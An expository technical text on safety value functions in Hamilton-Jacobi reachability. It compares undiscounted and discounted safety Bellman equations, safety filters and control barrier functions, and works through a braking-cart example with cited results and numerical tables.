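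The cart illustrates both cases. Where V* = 2 − x − v²/(2a), its slopes are −1 in position and −v/a in speed, so its rate of change is −v − (v/a)(u + d). With full braking against the worst push, u + d = −a and the rate is zero. Where V* = 2 − v, the first term is zero, and V* rises at rate a because the cart is slowing.

If the constraint applies only until a deadline T, the value also depends on the time t. The second term then gains ∂V/∂t, and V(x, T) = h(x). *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) uses V(x, t) ≥ 0 to mark the states from which the controller can stay inside the limits until the deadline. As T grows, the dependence on t disappears.

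V* has no gradient at a kink, such as where 2 − v equals 2 − x − v²/(2a). Wrong solutions can satisfy the equation everywhere a gradient exists, so the theory uses viscosity solutions. As *Viscosity CBFs* (Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert, 2025) describes, these replace the missing gradient with the gradients of smooth functions that touch V* at the kink from above or below. The minimum of the equation's two terms must be at least zero for any function touching from above and at most zero for any function touching from below. At the cart's kink, V* is the smaller of two smooth functions, so no smooth function can touch it from below. For those touching from above, the first term is zero and the second lies between 0 and a, so the minimum is zero and V* meets the condition.

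States with V* = 0 need more care in continuous time than in discrete time. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, prove that if the value is positive, the controller can successfully answer every opponent strategy, and if it is negative, one opponent strategy defeats every control signal. Their result does not cover a value of zero, which occurs in the earlier example with rate u + d and only the state 0 permitted. With h = −|x|, V*(0) = 0, although the opponent can always push the state off 0. Under the relaxed definition of invariance, the sign test is correct there too.

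Authors differ on whether states with value zero are safe. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, count them as unsafe, while Hsu and colleagues count them as safe. These states usually form a boundary with no thickness, so on a physical machine the difference is far smaller than any modelling error.

### V* is one solution among many

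Any constant c below the minimum of h solves the discrete equation, because setting V equal to c everywhere makes the right-hand side min{h(x), c} = c. Akametalu and colleagues, who cap their distance function between −L and L, point out that every constant below −L is therefore a solution. Such a solution is negative everywhere, so every state would be classified as unsafe.

Other wrong solutions are less obvious. If the system never moves, so that x' = x, the equation becomes V(x) = min{h(x), V(x)}, and every function V ≤ h satisfies it, although the correct solution is V* = h. More generally, if V* is a solution, then so is min{V*, c} for any constant c, because capping V* at c caps both sides of the equation.

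V* is the largest of all solutions. To see this, let W be any solution for which a best control exists at each state, and suppose the controller always chooses the control that maximises the worst-case value of W at the next state. The equation then gives W(x') ≥ W(x) for every disturbance, so W never falls along the trajectory. Since h ≥ W at every state, h stays at or above the starting value W(x). This policy guarantees at least W(x), so V*(x) ≥ W(x).

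The same argument shows that the states with W ≥ 0 form a robust invariant set. An exact solution other than V* can therefore underestimate a state's safety but never overestimate it. An approximate solution can overestimate it. If the equation holds only to within 0.001, W may fall by 0.001 at every step, and a trajectory that starts at a state with W = 0.5 may violate the constraint after just over 500 steps.

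One finds the largest solution by starting from h:

V₀(x) = h(x),

V_{k+1}(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of min over d of V_k(f(x, u, d)) }.

V_k(x) is the highest minimum of h that the controller can guarantee over the first k steps from x. It never rises as k grows and never drops below V*. The states where V_k is non-negative form the set K_k from the recursion for Ω*, as long as the maxima exist. For the cart at (1.4, 1.0) with the worst push, V_k turns negative at k = 147 and settles near −0.4 after about 400 passes, when the cart has come to rest. Under the continuity and compactness conditions above, V_k converges to V* at every state. It fails to converge to V* in the countdown example because V_k stays positive at the starting state for every k.

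The iteration converges to V* from h or from any other guess that is nowhere below V*. After one pass, such a guess is nowhere above h, and its later iterates lie between V* and the iterates that started from h. V* for a weak disturbance can therefore be the starting guess for a stronger one, since strengthening the disturbance can only lower V*. Going from a stronger disturbance to a weaker one is not guaranteed to work, because the iteration may stop at a solution smaller than V*. Akametalu and colleagues introduced a discount factor partly to remove this restriction, so that a solution for one system could speed up the computation for a similar one.

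A second continuous-time form drops h from the equation and prevents the value from increasing as the time horizon grows. According to *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026), the two forms agree when the computation starts from the constraint function. From another starting function, the second form yields the largest invariant subset of the states where that function is non-negative. This subset can include forbidden states if the starting function is non-negative there, because the equation no longer contains h to exclude them.

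### V* can jump

V* can be discontinuous even when f and h are continuous. Let x' = 2x, with no control or disturbance, and let h(x) = max(1 − |x|, −1). The permitted states satisfy |x| ≤ 1. From x = 0 the state never moves, so V*(0) = 1. From any other state, however close to zero, |x| doubles at every step and h eventually reaches −1, so V*(x) = −1.

Each V_k is continuous, since V_k(x) = max(1 − 2ᵏ|x|, −1). Its graph has a spike of height 1 at zero, which narrows with each iteration. Close enough to zero, V_k is still almost 1 while V* is −1, so the largest error remains about 2 regardless of the number of iterations. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues prove that with a finite deadline the value function is continuous whenever the trajectory score is, so the jump in V* at zero comes from the infinite horizon. Choi and colleagues list possible discontinuity and multiple solutions as the two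 defects of the undiscounted formulation.

In this example, a continuous approximation, such as an ordinary neural network, must be wrong by at least 1 somewhere near x = 0. The cart's V* has no jumps, because a slightly higher speed increases the stopping distance only slightly.

### What the size of V* means

The proof that Ω* is the set of states where V* ≥ 0 uses only the sign of h. Two constraint functions that permit the same states therefore give the same Ω*, but they can give V* very different magnitudes. For the cart, h is the smaller of a distance and a speed, which have no natural common scale.

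Ranking safe states by V* can give different results in different units. Without a disturbance, V* is 0.375 at (0.5, 1.5) and 0.1 at (1.9, 0), so the moving cart ranks as safer. If speed is measured in units ten times larger, the margins 2 − v and v + 2 shrink to a tenth. V* then falls to 0.05 for the moving cart and remains 0.1 for the one at rest, which reverses the ranking even though both states are as safe as before. V* is a distance or a speed margin, depending on which term is smallest, and not a probability of staying safe.

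At the extreme, h is 1 at every permitted state and −1 elsewhere. V* is then 1 on Ω* and −1 outside, which is enough for the sign test, but its value does not fall as the state approaches the boundary from inside. Hsu and colleagues report that learning from such binary signals tends to be slow, while a graded h also lets the learner learn from near-failures.

### Safe actions and the fallback policy

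V* gives a direct formula for the set of safe controls at a state x in Ω*:

U*(x) = { u : V*(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0 for every d }.

Checking this requires f. The safety Q-function avoids that by storing the value of a control and a disturbance directly:

Q*(x, u, d) = min{ h(x), V*(f(x, u, d)) }.

A control u is safe at x when Q*(x, u, d) ≥ 0 for every d, and V*(x) is the maximum over u of the minimum over d of Q*(x, u, d).

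For the cart near the curved boundary, where V* = 2 − x − v² with pushes of up to 0.5, the safe controls are approximately those with

u ≤ −1 + 100 V*/v.

The factor 100 comes from the time step of 0.005. At speed 1, every control is safe if V* is at least 0.02. At V* = 0.01 the motor may no longer push forwards, and at V* = 0 only full braking is safe. The restriction applies only in a very thin layer, and outside it the controller may apply any control for one step.

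A safe policy must take its controls from U*(x) even when transitions are random. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves this by accounting for every possible next state, so even a small probability of an unsafe action rules out a safety guarantee.

The fallback policy π* picks the control with the highest guaranteed V* at the next state:

π*(x) = the u that maximises the minimum over d of V*(f(x, u, d)).

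By the equation for V*, the value of the next state is then at least V*(x) under every disturbance. V* never falls along the trajectory, so a single policy achieves V* from every starting state. Li and colleagues note that such a policy stays as far from the limits as it can, which makes π* too cautious for most tasks. At position 0 and speed 1, it brakes the cart although the end of the track is far away, because a lower speed increases the smallest margin.

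Outside Ω*, Li and colleagues recommend the same policy, to reduce the violation and return to Ω* as soon as possible. Maximising V* reduces the violation but does not ensure the return. Suppose there is no disturbance and the cart stands still at position 3, one unit past the end. V* is −1, and no later control can undo a violation that has already occurred. Pulling back and standing still both give a next state with V* = −1, so maximising V* does not distinguish between them, and returning to the track requires a tie-breaking rule.

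### The switching filter

A safety filter lets another controller, the task policy, do the work and steps in only when necessary. Hsu and colleagues give the version based on V*. If the task policy proposes u, the filter applies

u, if V*(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0 for every d,

π*(x), otherwise.

If the current state is in Ω*, the next state is too, in the first case because of the test and in the second because π* never lowers V*. By induction, the system stays safe for all time, whatever the task policy proposes. The filter is also the least restrictive possible. It overrides a control only if some disturbance could then push the state out of Ω*, and it leaves every policy that is already safe on Ω* unchanged.

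*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) extends the construction to requirements about the order of events, such as visiting one place before another. The value function then depends on the history of states and scores how well the best continuation can satisfy the requirement. The filter allows the proposed action if it leaves that score non-negative and otherwise uses the fallback policy.

The main practical drawback is abrupt switching. Suppose the cart starts at rest at position 0, the task policy always applies full force to the right, and no outside push occurs, although the filter allows for pushes of up to 0.5. The cart accelerates freely until it reaches the boundary of Ω* near position 0.67, at speed 1.15, and the filter then brakes fully. With no push, the cart slows faster than in the worst case and its state moves slightly back into Ω*, so the filter lets the task policy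 accelerate again. This cycle of about three steps of full braking and one of full acceleration repeats for some 2.3 seconds while the cart creeps towards the end of the track.

*On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) reports the same behaviour in a simulation with obstacles. The filter prevented the collisions that the unfiltered controller caused, but the control jumped between its limits near an obstacle.

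The proof of safety holds for any control in U*(x), so the filter does not have to use the fallback policy. If the cart's filter instead applied the safe control closest to the proposed one, the formula for safe controls above would give a nearly constant u = −0.5 along the boundary, with the same average braking and no jumps. Filters based on control barrier functions intervene smoothly in a related way.

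The continuous-time filter in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) tests the current state instead of the next one. It applies the task control while V*(x) > 0 and switches to the fallback control at V*(x) = 0. This is correct if the filter can react at the moment the state reaches the boundary, but a digital controller acts only at intervals and can miss that moment. At speed 1 and V* = 0.01, the cart's current state passes the test, but one step of full acceleration with the worst push lowers V* by 0.02, so the cart has left Ω* by the next check.

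## What discounting does to the set

The switching filter and the fallback policy both require V*. Iterating the safety equation finds V*, but only if the starting guess is nowhere below V*. A learning algorithm cannot guarantee this, because a neural network starts with random values and may fall below V* at any point in training. Most learning methods therefore add a discount factor to the equation. The discounted equation has one solution, and iteration converges to it from any starting guess, but this solution differs from V* and defines a different set.

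### Why learning needs a contraction

An update is a contraction if it multiplies the largest gap between any two functions by at most a fixed factor below 1. It then has exactly one solution, and further updates shrink any early error. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) uses this property to prove that Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning, converges with probability 1 on an equation of this kind when the values are stored in a table. Versions with neural networks use the same update but lack this guarantee.

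BV denotes the result of applying one pass of the undiscounted iteration to a function V. Every constant below the minimum of h solves the undiscounted equation, so B leaves the gap between two such constants unchanged and is not a contraction. But B never increases the largest gap between two functions. If V exceeds W by at most ε at every state, then the best value the controller can guarantee at the next state is also at most ε higher under V, and taking the minimum with h cannot increase the difference.

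### The discounted safety equation

In 2019, Fisac and co-authors mixed this pass with the present value of h:

V_γ(x) = (1 − γ) h(x) + γ min{ h(x), max over u of min over d of V_γ(f(x, u, d)) }.

Their version had no disturbance, but the arguments below still hold with the minimum over d. The right-hand side is a contraction. If we apply it to two functions V and W and subtract the results, the (1 − γ)h terms cancel, which leaves γ(BV − BW). Since B never widens the gap between two functions, each pass shrinks the gap to at most γ times its previous size.

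Hsu and colleagues interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends at the current step. The score is the current h if the episode ends, and the lower of h and the value of what follows if it continues. This interpretation is exact when h never rises along the trajectory. Otherwise, V_γ can be somewhat higher than the average score, because the equation compares h with the average of the later scores rather than with each one.

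An episode that ends before a violation counts as safe, even if the violation was already unavoidable. The solution is therefore too optimistic, and one can prove this by starting the discounted iteration from V* itself. The first pass gives (1 − γ)h + γV*, which is at least V* because h is. A higher input never gives a lower output, so later passes cannot fall below V* either, and they converge to V_γ. The equation also shows that V_γ never exceeds h. Hence

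V* ≤ V_γ ≤ h, and Ω* ⊆ {x : V_γ(x) ≥ 0} ⊆ K.

For every γ below 1, the discounted equation gives an outer approximation, which contains every state that can be kept safe and may also contain states that cannot.

### A chain of doomed states

Suppose the system moves along a chain of states with no choice of control. h is 1 at each of them until the system reaches a failure state, where h is −1 and the system stays. All the states on the chain are doomed, and V* is −1 at each. One step before failure, V_γ is (1 − γ) + γ(−1) = 1 − 2γ. Each step further back replaces the value V by (1 − γ) + γV, so at n steps from failure

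V_γ = 1 − 2γⁿ.

For a state that cannot avoid failure, the discounted value is negative near the failure and positive far from it. Such a state counts as safe when the failure is at least 7 steps away at γ = 0.9, 69 steps at γ = 0.99, and 693 steps at γ = 0.999.

The accepted set is not invariant either. At γ = 0.9, the state 7 steps from failure passes the test, but its only successor, 6 steps from failure, does not. A filter based on V_γ would let the system move down the chain and then switch to the fallback policy in a state where no policy can prevent failure.

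The distance from failure at which the error starts also depends on the size of h, which had no effect on Ω*. If h is −9 at the failure state instead of −1, the value is 1 − 10γⁿ, and at γ = 0.99 a doomed state counts as safe only if it is at least 230 steps from failure. If h is −0.01 there, the state one step before failure already has a positive value, 1 − 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.0001. Such a small violation can easily occur, because many simulators end an episode at the first violation, when the system has barely crossed the limit. A designer using this equation should therefore make h strongly negative at failures.

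On the cart, h falls gradually as the end of the track approaches, which helps. For the doomed cart at position 1.4 and speed 1.0, V_γ is about 0.23 at γ = 0.99, so the state counts as safe. At γ = 0.999, V_γ is about −0.28, which has the correct sign. Because γ applies per step, the result also depends on the step length. With the cart's step of 0.005, the 69 chain steps at γ = 0.99 cover about a third of a unit of time, while a cart at top speed needs 4 units to stop. Halving the step without changing γ halves the time covered.

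### Raising γ towards 1

The usual remedy is to start training with a moderate γ and raise it gradually. A larger γ gives a lower solution, because the discounted equation can be written as V_γ = h − γ(h − BV_γ) and the bracket is never negative. As γ approaches 1, V_γ falls towards V* at every state, under the same continuity and compactness conditions as for the undiscounted iteration. However, where V* jumps, as in the earlier example x' = 2x, for every γ < 1 there are states near the jump whose value is far too high.

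The solution for each γ is at least V* everywhere, so it is a valid starting guess for the next, larger γ, and even for γ = 1. With exact arithmetic, one could therefore finish without a discount. But a learned approximation may be below V* in some states, and iterating at γ = 1 is not guaranteed to correct this error.

A larger γ makes learning slower and less reliable. Akametalu and colleagues cite a standard result for contractions that if a function satisfies the equation to within some residual, its distance from the solution is at most that residual divided by 1 − γ.

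| γ | Doomed chain states count as safe from | Passes to cut the error to 1% | Error bound for a residual of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 44 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 459 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 4,603 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps | 46,050 | 10 |

The distance in the second column grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), and so do the other two quantities. At γ = 0.9999 the error bound is useless on a problem where h lies between −1 and 1. These are worst-case figures, and learning often does better. Hsu and colleagues trained networks at a fixed γ of 0.9999 on a two-dimensional problem, and in another experiment obtained good approximations by raising γ slowly.

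Another remedy is to accept only states whose value is above some threshold η, though no general rule connects η with γ. On the chain at γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.9 rejects every doomed state up to 298 steps from failure. Like a safety margin on h, it also rejects the cart standing still at position 1.9, because V_γ cannot exceed h.

### Counting an early end as a failure

The direction of the error is not a property of discounting as such. Hsu and colleagues study reach-avoid problems, in which the system must reach a target without violating a limit on the way. Let l be a target function that is non-negative exactly in the target. With signs changed to match the convention here, and without a disturbance, their equation is

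V(x) = (1 − γ) min{l(x), h(x)} + γ min{ h(x), max{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) } }.

With discounting, an episode that ends before the system reaches the target counts as a failure, so the solution is too pessimistic. The accepted set provably lies inside the true set for every discount factor γ and grows towards it as γ approaches 1.

This suggests a way to get an inner approximation of Ω*. If the target is a set already known to be robust invariant and safe, a controller that reaches it without a violation can stay safe forever. States on the doomed chain have a negative value at every γ, because they never reach the target. But discounting can now wrongly exclude safe states. Suppose l is −1 outside the target and 1 inside it, and a safe state needs n steps to get there. Its value is then 2γⁿ − 1, so at γ = 0.9 safe states 7 or more steps away have negative values and are rejected.

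The guarantee holds only for the exact solution. When Hsu and colleagues trained networks on two simulated cars that move at constant speed and can only steer, the learned values had false-success rates of 6.6% and 7.9%. A false success is a case where the value predicts success but the learned policy fails.

### Shifting h before discounting it

In 2018, Akametalu and colleagues considered and rejected a more obvious idea, which is to discount h itself and score a trajectory by the minimum over t of γᵗh(x_t). Discounting should make later events matter less, but it shrinks a positive h towards zero, so a distant safe moment scores lower than a near one and the minimum picks the distant one.

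Their solution, called minimum discounted reward, is to make every score non-positive first. If h never exceeds L, they subtract L, discount, take the minimum and add L back:

Z(x) = L + U(x), where U(x) = min{ h(x) − L, γ max over u of min over d of U(f(x, u, d)) }.

This is also a contraction with factor γ. On the chain with L = 1, U is −2γⁿ and Z is 1 − 2γⁿ, the same as V_γ. In general, Z is looser than V_γ. Let G = V_γ − L. The discounted safety equation makes G a mixture of h − L, with weight 1 − γ, and a term no greater than the best guaranteed G at the next state, with weight γ. Since h − L is never positive, dropping it can't lower the sum, so G is at most γ times that next value. G is also at most h − L. It therefore never exceeds the right-hand side of the equation for U, and iterating that equation from G converges upwards to U, so G ≤ U. Hence V* ≤ V_γ ≤ Z for the same γ. For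 the cart at (1.4, 1.0), with γ = 0.999 and L = 2, Z is about 0.24, so its safe set includes this doomed state, which V_γ excludes.

The advantage of Z is that it also comes with an inner approximation. Suppose one knows a number N such that, under optimal play from any state, h reaches its lowest value within N steps. Then every state with

Z(x) > L(1 − γᴺ)

is safe. The test in the paper used a system like the cart, with positions from 0 to 4, speeds up to 3 and a maximum acceleration of 2. Stopping there takes at most 1.5 seconds, and the authors set the time bound at 2 seconds. Their two discount rates, 0.1 and 0.2 per second, put the cutoff at 18% and 33% of L, and the smaller rate gave the tighter bounds.

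The method gives no way to find N when a system's stopping time is unknown, and a cautiously large guess shrinks the inner set. The cart in the running example needs N = 800. With γ = 0.999, this gives a cutoff of 1.10, while h is at most 2. The inner set then excludes every state within 1.10 of a limit, even those where the cart is standing still.

Because the discounted iteration is a contraction, it should converge from any starting guess. Starting from zero everywhere, it ended within 0.0003 of the solution it reached from the standard start, while the undiscounted iteration failed to converge. The time saved by reusing an old solution varied. In a pursuit game on a grid with 80 points per dimension, starting from the previous solution cut the computation from 417 to 309 seconds when the evader became more agile, but only from 301 to 297 seconds when the pursuer did.

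### Keeping the sign by discounting h itself

Two 2026 papers from Delft University of Technology look for equations that are contractions and still mark the exact set. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, return to discounting h itself. Written for avoidance, in discrete time and with a disturbance, the equation is

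V(x) = min{ h(x), γ max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

The form that Akametalu and colleagues rejected is acceptable because γᵗ is positive, so multiplying by it never changes a sign. A trajectory therefore has a negative score exactly when h is negative somewhere along it. For systems without a disturbance, El-Hajj and colleagues prove that the value function is the only bounded solution of the Bellman equation and the only bounded continuous viscosity solution of the corresponding Hamilton–Jacobi equation. They start from the theory of barrier-value functions, where the exponent has the opposite sign.

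On the chain, a state n steps from failure has V = −γⁿ, which is negative for every n. If h stays non-negative and bounded forever, γᵗh(x_t) tends to zero, so its greatest lower bound is 0. Every safe state therefore has value 0, whether it lies at the boundary of Ω* or deep inside. The sign test is still correct with an exact solution. With an error of 0.01 in either direction, however, a user has to accept values down to −0.01 to avoid rejecting safe states at random. At γ = 0.99, the user then also accepts doomed states 459 or more steps from failure.

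That is better than the 69 steps for V_γ, so on the chain this equation can reach the same range with a smaller γ. But V_γ has a clear gap between most safe and unsafe states, and an error of 0.01 only reduces its limit from 69 steps to 68. The flat equation works only when errors are small. Setting a deadline of N steps makes the value positive again at safe states, but at most γᴺ times the largest h.

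El-Hajj and colleagues develop their theory for reaching a target and call the avoidance case "entirely analogous". The analogy holds for the sign but less well for how the function is used. In a reaching problem, the controller works among states that can reach the target, where the value varies and can be used to choose a direction. The value is flat over the states that cannot reach the target. In an avoidance problem, the flat region is Ω*, where the controller is supposed to stay, so the value does not change as the state nears the boundary. A fallback policy that picks the control with the highest value is therefore choosing by approximation errors alone until the state has left the set.

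The paper's experiments do not show how much this matters. In one, a system like the cart has to reach a target, which it can do from everywhere, so the reachable set has no boundary to compare. In the other, a car moving at constant speed has to steer around a disc. The learned boundary lined up well with a reference solution in the plots, but the paper gives no error figure. This is also an easy case for the equation. With the listed speed of 1, turning rate of up to 1 and disc radius of 0.5, a car that cannot avoid the disc hits it within about a second, or about ten Bellman steps, so even the latest failures keep over a third of their weight. This uses γ = 0.905, which follows from the listed discount rate and time step, although the parameter table prints 0.9512. A system that needs hundreds of steps to fail would be a harder test.

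The scale of the constraint function also made the task harder. With the listed parameters, its lowest value is about −0.025, at the centre of the disc, while it approaches 1 far away. All doomed states must therefore have values between −0.025 and 0, so a network error of a few hundredths would be enough to erase the unsafe set. The good match in the plots suggests that the network was more accurate than that near the disc. The paper acknowledges that it is an open question whether training converges to the right function when a network represents it.

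*Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) replaces the minimum with a discounted sum. The cost is zero outside a target and negative inside it, and the controller minimises the total. The total is negative only if the trajectory enters the target. For avoidance, the target becomes the set of failures and the controller maximises the total. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so standard algorithms apply unchanged.

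The sum has the same flat region, and Solanki and colleagues report that the zero level set is therefore "numerically degenerate and cannot be extracted directly". They instead took the boundary from a conventional reachability solution and checked that the new values inside it were all negative. A sum also weakens the signal from short violations, since a trajectory that enters the failure set for one step adds only one step's cost.

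In their learning experiment, at γ = 0.951, the network's values differed from a grid solution by 0.0215 on average and by 0.1006 at most. If the same errors occurred on the chain with discounted h, the average error would be enough to hide failures 77 or more steps away, and the largest would hide those 46 or more steps away. All of their experiments are about reaching. Neither paper includes a disturbance, so their proofs of exact agreement cover the viability kernel but not yet the robust set.

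### A yes-or-no equation without a discount

If one only wants to know whether a state is safe, the values between −1 and 1 are unnecessary. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, use a function b(x, u) that is 1 if taking control u at state x makes failure unavoidable and 0 otherwise. For a system without disturbance and with finitely many controls, it satisfies

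b(x, u) = 1 if x is a failure state, and otherwise b(x, u) = min over u' of b(x', u').

Without a discount, the label of the failure state passes back along the chain unchanged. Every solution therefore marks every state from which failure is unavoidable as unsafe, however far it is from failure.

The equation has several solutions because it is not a contraction, but they differ only in which safe states they label safe. Castellano and colleagues prove that every solution, apart from the one that labels everything unsafe, marks a controlled invariant set of permitted states. As in the earlier result for V*, an exact solution can underestimate safety but not overestimate it. They add that no state outside the marked set can reach it. If a permitted state outside had a control leading in, the equation would label that control 0, and the state would belong to the set. A solution may therefore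 omit a whole safe region that is isolated from the rest, but it cannot omit the outer part of a region if the system can move inwards from there.

| Equation | Value n steps before failure | Value if h = 1 forever | Doomed states accepted at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted V* | −1 | 1 | none |
| Discounted safety equation | 1 − 2γⁿ | 1 | from 69 steps |
| Minimum discounted reward, L = 1, sign test | 1 − 2γⁿ | 1 | from 69 steps |
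| Discounted h | −γⁿ | 0 | none if exact, from 459 steps with an error of 0.01 |
| Binary | 1 (unsafe) | 0 (safe), in the largest solution | none (no γ) |

Learning can still collapse into the solution that labels everything unsafe. To prevent this, Castellano and colleagues always include some states known in advance to be safe in the training data. The algorithm collects transitions, uses the equation to find those that lead to unsafe states, and trains a network until it reproduces all the labels. It then recomputes the labels and repeats the training until the new labels agree with the network. This check covers only the transitions in the data. A mistake elsewhere can spread, because without a discount its effect does not fade. For example, if a network wrongly labels the state 500 steps from failure as safe, labelling all the states further back as safe also satisfies the equation.

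The test task was a pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal, with five possible torques and a small grid of known safe states near the upright position. The experiment compared the binary method with the discounted safety equation at γ = 0.9999, using five training runs for each. The binary method had fewer failures during training, and its policy was safe in nearly all test episodes while choosing at random among all the controls it considered safe. The discounted method matched this only with a high threshold η, which left it fewer controls to choose from.

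However, discounting is unlikely to explain the difference. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, and at γ = 0.9999 an event 200 steps away still has 98% of its weight. On the chain, V_γ would be −0.96 at that distance. The discounted method's failures more probably came from errors in the learned values, which can be large when γ is so close to 1.

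## Control barrier functions and their relation to the maximal set

A safety filter can use any robust invariant set inside K, not only the maximal one given by V*, as long as it can determine which controls keep the state in the set. Control engineers usually describe such a set as S = {x : B(x) ≥ 0}, where B is a control barrier function, a function whose value a controller can always keep from falling too fast. The system and h determine V* completely, but any function that meets this condition can serve as B. A designer can therefore write one down and check it, though the certified set is usually smaller than the maximal one.

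### The rate condition

The set S must lie inside K, and in continuous time every state in S must satisfy

max over u of min over d of ∇B(x)·f(x, u, d) ≥ −α(B(x)),

where α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left-hand side is the best rate of change of B that the controller can guarantee. The usual choice is α(r) = κr with a constant κ > 0. (Many papers write γ for κ, but γ is the discount factor here.) B may then fall, but only in proportion to what is left of it. A controller that obeys the condition ensures

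B(x(t)) ≥ B(x(0)) e^(−κt).

With κ = 1, B keeps at least 37% of its initial value after one unit of time and 14% after two, and it never reaches zero.

A weaker condition is enough for invariance. Nagumo showed in the 1940s that a set with a smooth boundary is invariant if B does not fall at states where B = 0 (recounted in Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019, *Control Barrier Functions*). But that condition does not limit how fast the state approaches the boundary. Some later methods forbade B to fall anywhere, which makes every smaller set {B ≥ c} invariant too, so a system that has moved away from its limits can never move back towards them. The rate condition agrees with Nagumo's at the boundary and lets B fall inside the set.

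In discrete time the condition becomes

max over u of min over d of B(f(x, u, d)) ≥ β(B(x)),

where β is another continuous, strictly increasing function with β(0) = 0. Here invariance takes one line to prove. If B(x) ≥ 0, then β(B(x)) ≥ 0, so some control puts the next state in S under every disturbance, and the same holds from there.

The continuous-time proof needs an extra assumption, because the state can leave S even when the condition holds throughout S. Suppose x falls at a rate of 1 whatever the controller does, and take B(x) = x³ and α(r) = 3r^(2/3). The condition holds at every x ≥ 0, yet x passes through 0 and leaves S. Ames and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring B to have a non-zero gradient on the boundary, which x³ does not have. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, drop such assumptions about B and instead work out which rate conditions are strong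 enough to keep the state in S. With α(r) = κr, for example, x³ violates the condition at every positive x below 3/κ.

A filter based on B applies the control closest to the task policy's choice among those that satisfy the rate condition. If the control enters f linearly and its limits are linear too, finding this control is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve in real time even for systems with many state variables.

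### Why hand-designed functions certify less

S is never larger than Ω*, and how much smaller it is depends on the shape the designer picks. For the cart in continuous time, with pushes of up to 0.5, one candidate is an ellipse:

B(x, v) = 1 − x²/4 − v².

The rate of change of B is −xv/2 − 2v(u + d). With full braking against the worst push, this is at least |v|(1 − |x|/2), which is never negative on the track, so B passes the test for every α. Its set has an area of 6.28, or 59% of Ω*. No other ellipse centred at the origin with its axes along position and speed passes with a larger area. For instance, the taller ellipse 1 − x²/4 − v²/2 has the state (1.9, 0.44) almost on its boundary, and from there the worst push carries the cart off the track, to about 2.09, even under full braking.

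The taller ellipse fails because of the limit on the motor. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* warns that a function designed without regard to control limits may be invalid once they apply, and that the quadratic program can then have no solution at some state. Many robust designs shrink S further by subtracting an upper bound on the disturbance's effect instead of computing its worst effect at each state.

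The rate condition does not itself prevent a barrier function from describing Ω*. Ames and colleagues state that if some control law keeps a system in a compact set, then any differentiable function that describes the set and has a non-zero gradient on its boundary satisfies the condition for some α. But such a function cannot describe a set with corners, because its zero set is smooth wherever its gradient is non-zero. Ω* often has corners, as the cart's does at (−2, 2) and (2, −2), and the function can then only approximate it.

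A smaller set leaves room to recover from noise and modelling errors. If the rate condition also holds in a region around S, the filter drives the state back to S after it has been pushed out. A filter that uses all of Ω* lacks this margin, because outside Ω* no policy can guarantee safety against every disturbance.

### V* as a barrier function, and what a kink costs

Wherever V* is differentiable, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs inequality implies that the controller can keep V* from decreasing. V* therefore satisfies the rate condition for every α. If V* is differentiable throughout Ω* and has a non-zero gradient on the boundary, it is a barrier function for the whole set.

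On the cart near the curved boundary, the rate condition for V* allows the controls with

u ≤ −1 + κV*/(2v).

The switching filter's test gave a limit of −1 + 100V*/v, which corresponds to κ = 200. At that rate the controller may use up the margin in one step of 0.005. With κ = 20, the limit at speed 1 takes effect when V* drops to 0.2 instead of 0.02. If the expected push does not come, the cart settles close to V* = v/20 and brakes with about half its force, rather than alternating between full braking and full acceleration as it does under the switching filter.

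However, the cart's V* is the smallest of three functions and has kinks where two of them are equal. The condition must be checked at these kinks too. Suppose a state has two coordinates, y and z. The controller moves y at any rate between −1 and 1, while z always falls at a rate of 1. Let B = z − |y|. If y is not zero, the controller can keep B constant by shrinking |y| as fast as z falls, so the condition holds. But z falls forever, and S contains only states with z ≥ 0, so every trajectory leaves S. The controller cannot prevent this because |y| cannot shrink any further at the kink y = 0, so B falls there at a rate of at least 1.

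Hirsch and colleagues close this gap in their work on viscosity barrier functions by using the touching functions that the theory uses for V*. At a kink, every smooth function that touches B from above must satisfy the rate condition. In the example, the function z touches B from above at y = 0 and falls at a rate of 1, so B violates the condition near the tip of the wedge. If V* is continuous, it satisfies the condition because it is a viscosity solution.

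For systems without a disturbance, a continuous function B passes this test with α(r) = κr if and only if, from any initial state x(0) with B(x(0)) > 0 and for any fraction θ < 1, some control signal keeps B above θB(x(0))e^(−κt) at all times t ≥ 0. The pointwise maximum of two such functions also passes, just as a union of controlled invariant sets is controlled invariant, but their pointwise minimum may fail.

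The guarantee does not extend to states where B = 0. In one example, S is a disc of radius 1, and inside it the first coordinate never changes while the second changes at a rate of +1 or −1. At the point (1, 0), the state must move, and either direction takes it out of the disc.

At a kink in a continuous V*, the gradient used in the filter's constraint does not exist, although the kink does not make any state less safe. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* proves that its quadratic program has a solution, but only for states where the gradient exists. At other states, it uses the gradient of a function that touches V* there. The choice of gradient matters because, at the cart's kinks, a filter that uses the gradient of only one of the two functions that meet there may let the other fall too fast.

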